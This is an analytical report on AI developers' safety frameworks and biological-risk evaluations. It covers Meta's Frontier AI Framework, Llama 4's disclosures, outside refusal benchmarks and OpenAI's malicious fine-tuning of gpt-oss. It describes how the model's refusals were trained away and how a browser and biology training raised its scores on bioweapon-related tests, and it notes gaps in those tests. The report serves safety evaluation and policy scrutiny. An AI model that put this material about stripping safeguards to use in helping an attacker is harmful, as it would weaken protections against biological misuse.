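Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". In its earlier Llama 3.1 study, Meta described the control teams as having only the internet. Adding AI models to the baseline can change a model's risk level even if its performance stays the same.

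Suppose Meta's staff would call a gain of 15 percentage points significant, and that J, now somewhat weaker than K, already lets 24% of teams succeed.

| What the control teams can use | Success without K | Success with K | Uplift from K | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and the web | 10% | 30% | 20 points | High |
| Textbooks, the web and J | 24% | 30% | 6 points | Moderate |

J would have passed with an uplift of 14 points over textbooks and the web. With J in the baseline, Meta can publish K. The next developer compares its model with K, and if 44 teams in 100 succeed with that model, its uplift is 14 points and it also passes. After three releases, each rated moderate, the success rate has risen from 10% to 44%. If the last model had come first, its uplift would have been 34 points and Meta's rule would have prevented its release. Whether a model can be released under the rule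 can therefore depend on which others came out before it.

Meta does not specify how control teams should use existing models. If J were a closed model that refused dangerous requests, a fair control group would have to use it with the refusals in place, because an attacker would face them too. If Meta instead compared K's benchmark scores with J's, it would count some of J's abilities that the public could not easily use.

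Developers chose different baselines for measuring uplift. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 comparison, OpenAI used the tools of 2021 and Anthropic the online resources of 2023, while Amazon, like Meta, used whatever is currently available. The Forum added in its June report that Microsoft explicitly included existing open-weight models in its baseline.

OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to respond to rivals. If another company released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards, but only after confirming that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promised to stay more cautious than the rival and to press for regulation. Under Meta's Framework, a rival's release automatically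 lowers the measured uplift, so Meta would not have to announce or justify a change.

A moving baseline has its defenders. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer that keeps to a fixed standard could fall behind less careful competitors. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for models well below that level. Meta could use its reference class to divide its testing effort in a similar way. However, Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

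*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but says developers must define the baseline clearly. It warns against including models that competitors are expected to release, because every company could then justify being reckless by predicting that others will be. Meta avoids this problem by counting only existing models. Even so, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites "uniquely enable" as an example of a standard that depends on competitors, so that if one company becomes less careful, the standard becomes weaker for others too.

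### Moving a model from critical to high

Meta can revise a critical finding. When a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and tries to reduce the risk. Its experts also check whether an attacker would still face other barriers to causing the catastrophe. If so, Meta adds those barriers to the Framework as new threat scenarios and reassesses the model, which can then move from critical to high. If not, Meta does not resume development until it has adequate mitigations.

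If a later version of K lets novices carry out laboratory protocols that they could not manage with any other tool, it meets the second CB 1 scenario and is critical. If Meta's experts then conclude that novices still could not obtain restricted materials, and that K does not help them do so, they add a scenario about obtaining materials, and K moves from critical to high.

The clause rests on a sound idea, because an attack fails if any of its steps fails. But Meta calls its threat scenarios "potentially sufficient" to produce a catastrophe and also says that each describes an essential part of the route to one. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If completing a scenario were sufficient, there would be no further barriers to find. If a scenario is only one essential part, many models could enable it without making the catastrophe possible, and Meta should have worked out the remaining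 parts before testing.

Meta claims that each scenario is essential, and concludes that if a model cannot enable a scenario, "we know" that nobody can use the model to bring about the catastrophe. This holds only if attackers have no other route. Meta acknowledges that it may need to add scenarios later, so it can't be sure that its present list covers every route.

The timing also invites suspicion, because Meta would look for extra barriers after an expensive model had crossed the threshold, when it had the most to gain from finding one. The barriers might well be real, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Meta was using them as an excuse.

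The clause weakens the framework less for open weights than it first seems to, because Meta does not release high-risk models either. Its immediate effect is to let development resume. The model's later classification is less certain, since Meta says in one passage that the model can move to high, but in its table of thresholds mentions only assigning "the appropriate risk threshold". Meta does not explain what happens to the original scenario, which the model still enables.

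### Why there are no numbers

Meta set no numerical threshold for either main judgement in the procedure. Experts decide through discussion whether a model performs well enough on the enabling capabilities to need further testing. They also decide whether its uplift is significant, with outside specialists "where appropriate". Senior staff approve the final assessment, and a leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more mitigations or approve the release.

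Meta's reason is that the science of evaluation is "not sufficiently robust" to provide definitive measures of uplift. Other developers were in much the same position. The Frontier Model Forum found that every biological threshold it compared relied on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Stelling and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of twelve developers and scored eight of them at 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds.

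This is a good reason not to claim that any particular number marks the boundary of safety, but a weaker reason to publish no number at all. Meta could have published a provisional figure for the smallest effect its uplift studies should detect, and revised it later. Without one, staff decide whether K's 20 points are significant only after seeing the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management standards usually base such limits on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

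Meta says that it will consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release models below the critical risk level. That includes high-risk models, yet Meta says elsewhere that it will not release those externally. Meta most likely means that benefits will influence how it releases moderate-risk models and how it continues to develop high-risk ones. But the Framework has no rule to prevent a model's benefits from swaying Meta towards judging that its uplift is not significant.

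### Published ratings

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta's Framework ranked fourth with 21%, just above the median of 18%. Anthropic's came first with 34%.

Meta's focus on outcomes earned it some of its best scores, including the highest for modelling how harm could come about (41%), since few other developers had published concrete threat scenarios. It also led in describing the risks it would not tolerate (75%). It scored much lower where the Framework depends on Meta's own discretion. Its safeguard thresholds received 10% because the Framework promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". Meta also received 10% for external review and 0% for internal audit.

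In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* gave Meta a D overall and a D+ for its safety framework. Google DeepMind and xAI also received a D+ for their frameworks, while Anthropic and OpenAI received a C. Stelling and colleagues report that another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% overall. They explain that these broader ratings also consider factors such as safety research and published model reports, whereas their own assessment covered only written commitments.

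These scores don't measure whether Meta set its biological thresholds at the right level. Stelling and colleagues credit a company for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. They also score commitments without checking whether the company keeps them. Meta's first major open-weight release after it adopted the Framework was Llama 4, two months later.

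## Llama 4: what was tested and how outsiders judged it

On 5 April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, though each uses only 17 billion at a time. Both accept images as well as text. In the launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model of nearly two trillion parameters that it was still training and had used to teach Maverick.

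Meta described its chemical and biological testing of Llama 4 in two sentences and published no result.

### What Meta disclosed

In the launch post, Meta described its training data filtering, the add-on filters it offered developers, and GOAT, an automated tester that simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. Meta did not mention chemical or biological weapons in the post.

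The two sentences are in Llama 4's model card, a standard summary of how a developer built and tested a model. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* reproduces the card. In the first sentence, Meta writes that it applied "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. In the second, Meta writes that it did more red-teaming and checked for answers that broke its content policies in this area.

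In 2024, Meta asked almost the same question about Llama 3.1 and reported that it found no meaningful uplift. For Llama 4, it published the question but did not report what it found. It did not name any tests or say whether any of them compared people with and without the model. It also gave no score, threshold or risk level, and did not say that the results were reassuring.

Meta also does not identify the testers. It says it consults specialists in critical risk areas when setting goals for its red team, but the team itself consists of experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, content integrity and multilingual content. Biologists may have designed or run the other evaluations, since Meta calls some of them "expert-designed".

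It is also unclear which version was tested. Meta notes that it ran all reported evaluations on the models in bf16, a number format, but this only rules out the compressed copies it also published. The note doesn't show whether the testers used a version that refused dangerous requests, or whether they tested Scout, Maverick or both. The version mattered elsewhere in the launch. Meta advertised a high score for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but the score came from an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

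Meta disclosed somewhat more about cyberattacks. It says in the card that it worked out which capabilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and ran these on Llama 4 and comparable models. This is recognisably the procedure in its Frontier AI Framework, adopted two months earlier. The card's passage on chemical and biological weapons describes no such steps.

### Whether the Framework covered the release

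Meta doesn't mention the Framework in the card or the launch post, and it does not appear to have said elsewhere whether the Framework applied to Llama 4. The text doesn't settle the question, because Meta uses both "match or exceed" and "exceed" to define the Framework's scope. Meta also never says which models count as the most advanced, and for Llama 4 this omission matters more than the inconsistent wording.

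In the launch post, Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and was comparable to DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding. Meta did not claim that Maverick matched or beat the strongest reasoning models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows what Meta's claims, if correct, imply about Maverick.

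| "The most advanced models" means | Covered under "match or exceed"? | Covered under "exceed"? |
|---|---|---|
| The best models from any company, including reasoning models | Probably not | No |
| The rivals with which Meta compared Maverick | Yes | Doubtful, since it only equalled DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding |
| Meta's own earlier models | Yes | Yes |

The last reading is strained, because the Framework elsewhere compares models with those of other companies. But it shows how much the answer depends on how the Framework is read. Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. On that reading, the Framework might not have required Meta to assess Maverick, even though it was clearly more capable at science than Meta's previous model.

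The case that the Framework covers Behemoth is stronger. Meta said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, and the Framework applies during development, before any release. Meta also trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth, which gave Maverick some of Behemoth's ability. Meta reported no biology test of Behemoth in the launch documents either.

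If the Framework did apply, Meta must have rated the two released models "moderate", the only level at which the Framework allows release. But outsiders could only infer that rating from the release, and could not learn from it how Meta reached the rating. The Framework does not require Meta to publish its ratings. Meta wrote only that it planned to continue sharing "relevant information" through model cards and research papers.

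Meta's later conduct suggests it did not read the Framework's scope strictly. In September 2025 it assessed Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, against the Framework and published a rating of "moderate". If a model of that size qualified, Maverick presumably did too.

### What the scorecards measured

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared seven developers' disclosures about their tests for dangerous capabilities. It recorded that Meta reported chemical and biological testing for Llama 4, with "minimal details" and no quantitative results. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, including an uplift trial, and OpenAI and Google had published scores alongside human or AI baselines. By the institute's count, Meta spent about one page of its model card on the most severe risks,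 compared with 8 pages for Google, 16 for OpenAI and 36 for Anthropic.

Those three companies mostly sell access to closed models. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, reported no tests for dangerous capabilities, nor did xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta was therefore ahead of several competitors, although an open-weight developer arguably needs to show more before release than a closed one.

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D for risk assessment in its index that summer. It credited three other companies with substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological terrorism, but one reviewer complained that even these three usually left out the reasoning connecting a test to the risk. That December, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was again among the companies with the worst grades in the index's next edition, this time out of eight.

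These grades are fair assessments of disclosure, but they add little evidence about Llama 4 itself because the graders had the same two sentences to read as everyone else. A company that ran excellent tests and kept them private would have received much the same grade for reporting as one that ran poor tests.

### Refusal tests by outsiders

Outsiders could test the models directly, and several groups measured how often Llama 4 refused harmful requests. The most relevant work for biology is *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields, 500 of them in biology. The researchers used a language model to write varied requests based on hazardous scientific terms, and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer broke a detailed safety policy.

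| Model | Biology requests that drew a policy-violating answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.8% |
| Llama 405B | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2% |

With 500 requests, the margin of error on each figure is about four percentage points or less, so Maverick really did refuse more than Scout, and both refused more than Meta's older 405B model. Maverick also did better than some closed models, but it gave a violating answer to 144 of the 500 requests with its weights unaltered.

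The rates probably overstate how often the models would fail on ordinary harmful requests. *SoSBench* dropped terms that never drew a harmful answer from any of three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, so the remaining requests were known to get past weak safeguards. It also has no harmless counterparts to its requests, so a model that refused to discuss biology at all would score perfectly. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national security and public safety, avoids this problem by pairing each of its 500 harmful requests with a benign one.

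Maverick scored in the middle of the field on two general safety benchmarks, neither of which is specific to biology. It averaged 0.91 out of 1 on Stanford's HELM Safety suite, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and behind GPT-5 at 0.98 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark*, 2025). Its weakest result in that suite was 0.66 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On Stanford's HELM AIR suite, which covers a wider range of legal and social risks, it averaged 0.71, below Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 at 0.79 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark*, 2025).

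A capable attacker could train the refusals away, so none of these figures would reassure anyone worried about one. *SoSBench* also tested six models that others had specialised for science or medicine, several of which were built on earlier Llama models. All six gave violating answers to at least 55% of the biology requests.

### The biology scores Meta published in September

Meta published scores for Llama 4's biology knowledge more than five months after the release, in a report on a different model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025), published on 24 September 2025, compared Code World Model with three open-weight models that were already available, including Llama 4 Maverick. The figures below are from the version of the report dated May 2026, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

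| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio: 1,273 questions on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 86.3% ± 1.9 | not given |
| Virology Capabilities Test: solving problems in virology experiments (101 text-only questions) | 27.3% ± 7.4 | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 22.0% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test: practical knowledge of high-priority pathogens | 39.4% ± 8.6 | 48.1% ± 8.8 | 31.0% |
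| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test: solving practical laboratory problems (200 questions) | 41.8% ± 6.7 | 47.4% ± 6.2 | 33.0% |
| BioLP-Bench: finding the mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol | 15.9% ± 2.6 | 25.0% ± 3.1 | not given |

Maverick scored above the expert baseline on all three tests that had one, but only the molecular biology result is clearly higher. On virology and human pathogens, its confidence interval includes the experts' score. Even in molecular biology, Meta treats the expert figure as exact, although it is the median of a group of biologists who each answered only the questions in their own area. On LAB-Bench, another set of practical biology tasks, Maverick scored below the experts except in a literature search where it had a tool for finding the right paper.

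Meta saw few refusals from any model and none from Maverick on WMDP-Bio, so refusals do not explain these scores. Other testing choices may have understated Maverick's abilities. Meta left out every question with images, although Maverick can read images and the Framework lists interpreting scientific images among the abilities that could enable an attack. Meta also did no malicious fine-tuning.

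Under the Framework, results like these should have prompted a closer look. A model that matches or beats specialists on written laboratory problems may have the PhD-level proficiency that Meta lists for all three of its biological outcomes. Even that proficiency would not show that Maverick could help a novice in a real laboratory, or that it had the other capabilities on Meta's list. But the scores make it harder to assume that Llama 4 was too weak in biology to need further examination.

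Meta gave Maverick no risk level in this report but used it as part of the baseline. It concluded that Code World Model was safe to publish because the model performed at or below the level of models people could already download. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable if the comparison models are well chosen. Meta therefore justified releasing Code World Model partly by comparing it with Llama 4, which had been released without any published biology result.

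### Did the open weights let outsiders check?

Meta answers the complaint that it published too little with an argument in its Framework. It says that releasing weights allows "the broader community to independently assess the capabilities" of its models, which should improve both the models and the science of evaluation. The argument has some merit, because anyone with suitable hardware can run WMDP-Bio or BioLP-Bench on Maverick and compare the result with Meta's. They can also remove the model's refusals before testing, which outsiders cannot normally do with a closed model.

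Outsiders mostly tested refusals. No outside group appears to have published a biology uplift study of Llama 4, or a test of a version fine-tuned on biology. The specialist organisation SecureBio helped create three of the tests in the table, but Meta's own staff produced the scores. Independent testing is expensive, and a good study would take weeks or months, by which time a dangerous model would already have been widely copied. Outside tests can therefore correct a developer's mistakes for the next release, but can't replace the evidence it needs before the current one. Meta could also have published scores in April without helping attackers, as its own September report showed.

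DeepSeek V3 was already available to download and was about as good as Maverick at reasoning and coding, so Llama 4 may have added little to what an attacker could do. Meta could have defended the release on these grounds, but it did not make this argument about biology in April and published no comparison of the two models on biological tasks.

There is no good reason to doubt that Meta ran some chemical and biological evaluations on Llama 4, but it did not publish the results, so readers cannot conclude that the models passed. Whether the tests met Meta's own standard is also unknown, because the Framework leaves the choice of tests to Meta's staff. By 2026 Meta was reporting far more. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* has a chapter of nearly 20 pages on chemical and biological risks.

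The tests very probably fell short of the stricter standard that outside researchers recommend for open weights, which includes hostile fine-tuning. In the September report, Meta still described hostile fine-tuning as something it intended to explore. Meta had left it out because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, although non-experts can use a copy that an expert has retrained. OpenAI had published the results of hostile fine-tuning on gpt-oss in August.

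## gpt-oss: testing a model fine-tuned for biological harm

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological weapons, as an attacker might after downloading it. They call this malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues describe the experiment in their paper on worst-case risks, and OpenAI adds details in the model card. The retrained model did very well on written biology questions but was worse than specialists at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The researchers also trained a version for hacking, which did no better on any test than o3, a closed OpenAI model.

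### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The last condition limits the scenario to the people for whom a release matters most, because someone who could build an equivalent model would gain little from downloading OpenAI's.

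The cost alone might not stop this attacker from building one. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on H100 chips, a type common in data centres, to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The attacker's main gaps are therefore expertise, training data and money for failed attempts.

OpenAI left better-equipped groups out of the experiment, including harmless ones. METR (2025), which tests AI models and reviewed the method before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from a stronger model than the one OpenAI released, without paying for the improvement.

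### How the researchers retrained the model

The researchers used reinforcement learning throughout. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They first trained the refusals out of a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b to make the helpful-only version.

OpenAI then gave this version a web browser and rewarded it for good answers to biology questions. Some of the questions came from public benchmarks, including WMDP and LAB-Bench. Others came from experts, including questions on tacit knowledge that OpenAI had developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI also had o3 insert errors into real laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Outside reviewers had recommended this last set, and OpenAI added it because early experiments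 showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols.

Much of this material resembled the tests that followed. One test, ProtocolQA, began as part of LAB-Bench, and Gryphon Scientific helped to write another. Training on similar questions usually raises a model's score more than its real skill. That would be a flaw in an ordinary benchmark, but here it makes a low score more informative, because a model that still does badly after such training probably lacks the skill.

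During the tests, OpenAI blocked the browser from opening sites that might contain the answers, such as protocols.io, where scientists share their procedures. It also used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review the flagged cases. Without these measures, a high score might have meant only that the model had found the original protocol. But an attacker would face no such block, so the tests may understate how much the model helps someone following a published procedure.

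### The tests and their expert baselines

The researchers used eight tests. Four were OpenAI's own, and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks from AI, supplied the rest.

| Test | What the model has to do | Size | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix an error in a published protocol | 108 questions | 54%, and a median of 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for unpublished protocols | 52 protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
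| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on things that specialists seldom write down | not given | 80% (consensus) or 63% (80th percentile) |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about creating a biological threat | not given | about 20% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio) | Solve problems in virology experiments | 101 text-only questions | 22% (average) |
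| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (SecureBio) | Show the knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens | not given | 31%, from Meta |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (SecureBio) | Show the knowledge needed for common laboratory methods | 200 questions | 33%, from Meta |
| World-Class Biology (SecureBio) | Answer questions that only a few experts could | 70 questions | not given |

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench because gpt-oss's training data may have included the published protocols used in ProtocolQA. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used, and changed several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure, they described three mistakes and their consequences. A mistake might be in how someone broke up a tissue sample, a step that written instructions seldom explain fully. OpenAI received more than 100 protocols and kept 52. Twelve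 other experts answered one question on each protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions.

The long-form questions come closest to weapons work. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A language model marks the answers against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's judgement.

SecureBio keeps three of its four tests private, so gpt-oss is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But in *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), SecureBio's executive director and director of AI, call it "an open question" how scores on such benchmarks translate into real-world risk.

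### Where the paper and the model card differ

The paper and the model card describe the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA differently. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues give it as the 80th percentile, a score that about four in five of the specialists did not beat. In the model card, OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus, which would normally mean the score of the answer that most of them chose. The paper's description seems more likely to be correct, since people who write short answers in their own words seldom produce one common answer to mark. The discrepancy matters little here, because gpt-oss also scored well below the median expert's 42%.

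On tacit knowledge, whether the retrained gpt-oss outperformed specialists depends on the baseline. It scored 75.7%, below the specialists' consensus score of 80% but better than most individual specialists, whose 80th-percentile score was 63%. The paper contains only the consensus figure, while OpenAI reports both in the card. A group's most common answer is usually more accurate than most of its members' answers because individual mistakes cancel out. The individual specialist is arguably the better comparison for a novice seeking advice, since few attackers could consult a panel.

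The virology figures differ most. In the main text of the card, OpenAI describes a test of 350 questions on which people averaged 40%. Wallace and colleagues describe a test of 101 questions without images, on which people averaged 22%. OpenAI notes in an appendix that it had updated an outdated version of the test, so the 40% probably comes from the old version.

A reader who uses the wrong human average will badly misjudge the model. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the text-only questions, which is about average if people score 40% and nearly twice the average if they score 22%. Even the comparison with 22% is rough, because the experts' average comes from the full test, including questions with images, which gpt-oss cannot read. SecureBio adds that its experts often answer only some of the questions.

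### What the retrained model could do

The table shows gpt-oss-120b's scores on OpenAI's own four tests at each step of the experiment. It also shows scores for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold for biology. OpenAI used a version of o3 that rarely refused, and gave it a browser too.

| Version | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
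|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with refusals in place | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Refusals removed, browser added | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Refusals removed, browser and biology training added | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| o3 with refusals removed and browser added | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Experts | 63% or 80% | about 20% | 42% or 54% | 36.4% |

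Removing the refusals had by far the largest effect. It raised the score on the long-form questions from zero to 62.5% without any new training in biology, because the model had previously refused to answer them.

The browser added about eight points on tacit knowledge and four on the long-form questions. The biology training then added less than five points on any test, and almost nothing on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. Attackers with far less money than the one they imagined could add a browser and remove refusals, so if these tests are a fair guide, they could get most of the improvement that a well-funded attacker would.

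gpt-oss scored more than three times as high as the experts on the long-form questions. This probably exaggerates the difference in ability, because a detailed rubric favours thorough answers. A language model with a browser can write one for all five stages, while a specialist may know one stage well and the others hardly at all. The result still suggests that gpt-oss can bring together information that a single specialist would not have to hand.

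Debugging protocols was the model's weak point. OpenAI targeted this most directly by training the model on protocols with deliberate errors, but that made little difference, at least in the amount OpenAI used. The model's ProtocolQA score rose by less than two percentage points, or about two questions in 108. On TroubleshootingBench, it gained between one and two questions in 52 over the whole experiment.

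The paper and the card also differ on how gpt-oss compares with o3 on tacit knowledge. In the paper's text, the retrained gpt-oss beats o3 by one point, but the paper's plotted scores show o3 about one point ahead, and OpenAI ranks o3 first in the card. A one-point difference is too small to matter. o3 led on the other three tests, by half a point on the long-form questions, 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points on TroubleshootingBench, even though only gpt-oss had received extra biology training for the experiment.

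The results on SecureBio's four tests were more mixed. The retrained gpt-oss scored three to five points higher on three of them than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser, but lower on virology. It scored higher than o3 on human pathogens and slightly higher on molecular biology, but lower on World-Class Biology. SecureBio also tried less structured methods, including long biological design tasks, exercises in which the model worked as an agent, and manual red-teaming. OpenAI reports that in this wider assessment gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth. Other open-weight models came close to gpt-oss on most of the tests, and much of the later argument for release was based on this comparison.

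### How much 52 questions can show

OpenAI's reassurance about debugging depends on two fairly small sets of questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 33% on 52 questions, the value under the square root is 0.33 × 0.67 / 52, or about 0.0043. Its square root is about 0.065, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.128, or about 13 percentage points either way. A model that scores 33% on TroubleshootingBench might therefore score between 20% and 46% on a very large set of similar protocols.

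This range is wide enough to make the main comparisons uncertain. The retrained gpt-oss scored 25.7%, or about 13 questions, and the expert threshold is 36.4%, or about 19. The same formula gives a range of roughly 14% to 38% for gpt-oss, which just includes the threshold. The TroubleshootingBench result alone therefore doesn't rule out that the model debugs protocols as well as the experts at that threshold.

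ProtocolQA gives firmer evidence because it has twice as many questions. The score of 28.2% on 108 questions has an uncertainty range of about 20% to 37%, which is below the median expert's 42% and far below 54%. Both tests support the conclusion that gpt-oss was worse than most specialists at this kind of written debugging, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

Repeating the questions would average out the variation between a model's answers to the same question, but it would not show how the model would do on protocols outside the test. A model that always solved the same 17 of the 52 protocols would score 33% on every one of a thousand repetitions, and its performance on other protocols would remain unknown. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* warns that its confidence intervals mix these two kinds of uncertainty.

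The experts' scores are uncertain as well. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so the threshold might have been noticeably higher or lower if OpenAI had recruited different people.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions, because a hard question is hard for both. The set is still small for such a comparison. If gpt-oss and o3 both solved the same 12 protocols, gpt-oss alone solved one more and o3 alone solved another five, the comparison would depend on just the six that only one model solved. Two equally good models would still produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time.

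Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that random error makes it hard to say whether two models are comparable. Reducing the margin of error to five points at a score of 33% would take about 340 independent questions. OpenAI already had 156 questions, three for each protocol, but the experts had answered only 52 of them. Three questions about one protocol also provide less information than questions about three different protocols.

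### Filtered training data and repeated attempts

OpenAI had tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering the text used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. It used filters built for GPT-4o to remove some harmful material, especially on biosecurity. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose pre-training had included considerably more biology. The two models scored about the same on both biology and general tests, so the reduction in biology data had no clear effect.

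The comparison is only weak evidence about filtering in general, because gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differ in much besides how much biology was in their training data. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one on the filtered text and one on all of it. The benchmarks may also cover little of what OpenAI removed, and a model with a browser can look up some of what it never learned. Still, these results don't suggest that the filter made gpt-oss much safer. Even a filter that works well can fail if someone later trains the model on the missing knowledge, a risk that outside researchers have since studied.

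To check whether more attempts would help, the researchers asked the model each tacit knowledge question many times and took its most common answer. The score did not improve. METR notes that OpenAI published a plot showing the effect of more attempts for one evaluation, although the reviewers had asked for such plots in both biology and hacking.

Voting of this kind corrects occasional slips. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option less often, the right one will win almost every vote once there are enough attempts. If the model prefers a particular wrong option, more attempts make that option more likely to win. The flat scores suggest that when gpt-oss missed a question, it usually chose the same wrong option each time, as one would expect if it lacked the knowledge.

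Someone working in a laboratory could use repeated answers differently, by trying one suggested fix, seeing whether it worked and then asking for another. If each suggestion had an independent 26% chance of being right, three suggestions would include a right one about 59% of the time. The real figure would be lower because a model tends to repeat itself, and each failed fix would use up time and materials. But scores that count one answer per question don't measure the advantage of retrying, which applies most to the debugging tests, where gpt-oss looked weakest.

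### How close this comes to the worst case

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why an attacker might get further than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly, because such data takes experts a long time to prepare. This could explain why the biology training added so little, or gpt-oss may already have learned nearly all that this kind of training could teach it. Plotting the scores against the amount of training data would help tell these explanations apart. If the scores were still rising at the largest amount, an attacker with more data could expect a better model.

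They also used simple scaffolding. The biology model had a browser, but no software for dividing a long task among copies of the model, tracking progress or choosing the best of several answers. Other researchers have improved models' results with such methods, mostly in hacking. Scaffolding costs much less than training and keeps improving after a release, so this part of the estimate is likely to go out of date first.

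The lack of further pre-training is a more serious gap. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning. A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, while reinforcement learning mostly improves how it uses that knowledge. They suggest that more pre-training, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have raised the scores further. The attacker they assumed could have paid for it, since a tenth of the computing that went into gpt-oss-120b would cost about $420,000 at the assumed $2 an hour.

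In other respects, OpenAI probably did better than a real attacker would. It used private data from specialists and the training system behind its own reasoning models, and the people running the experiment knew the model well. A small group with the same budget might waste much of it. The estimate may therefore be too high for most attackers and too low for the most capable ones. It is best read as the most that one expert team achieved with one main method.

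OpenAI also notes that gpt-oss can't read images, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on looking at results. This is an obstacle, but a user could describe an image in words or have another model interpret it.

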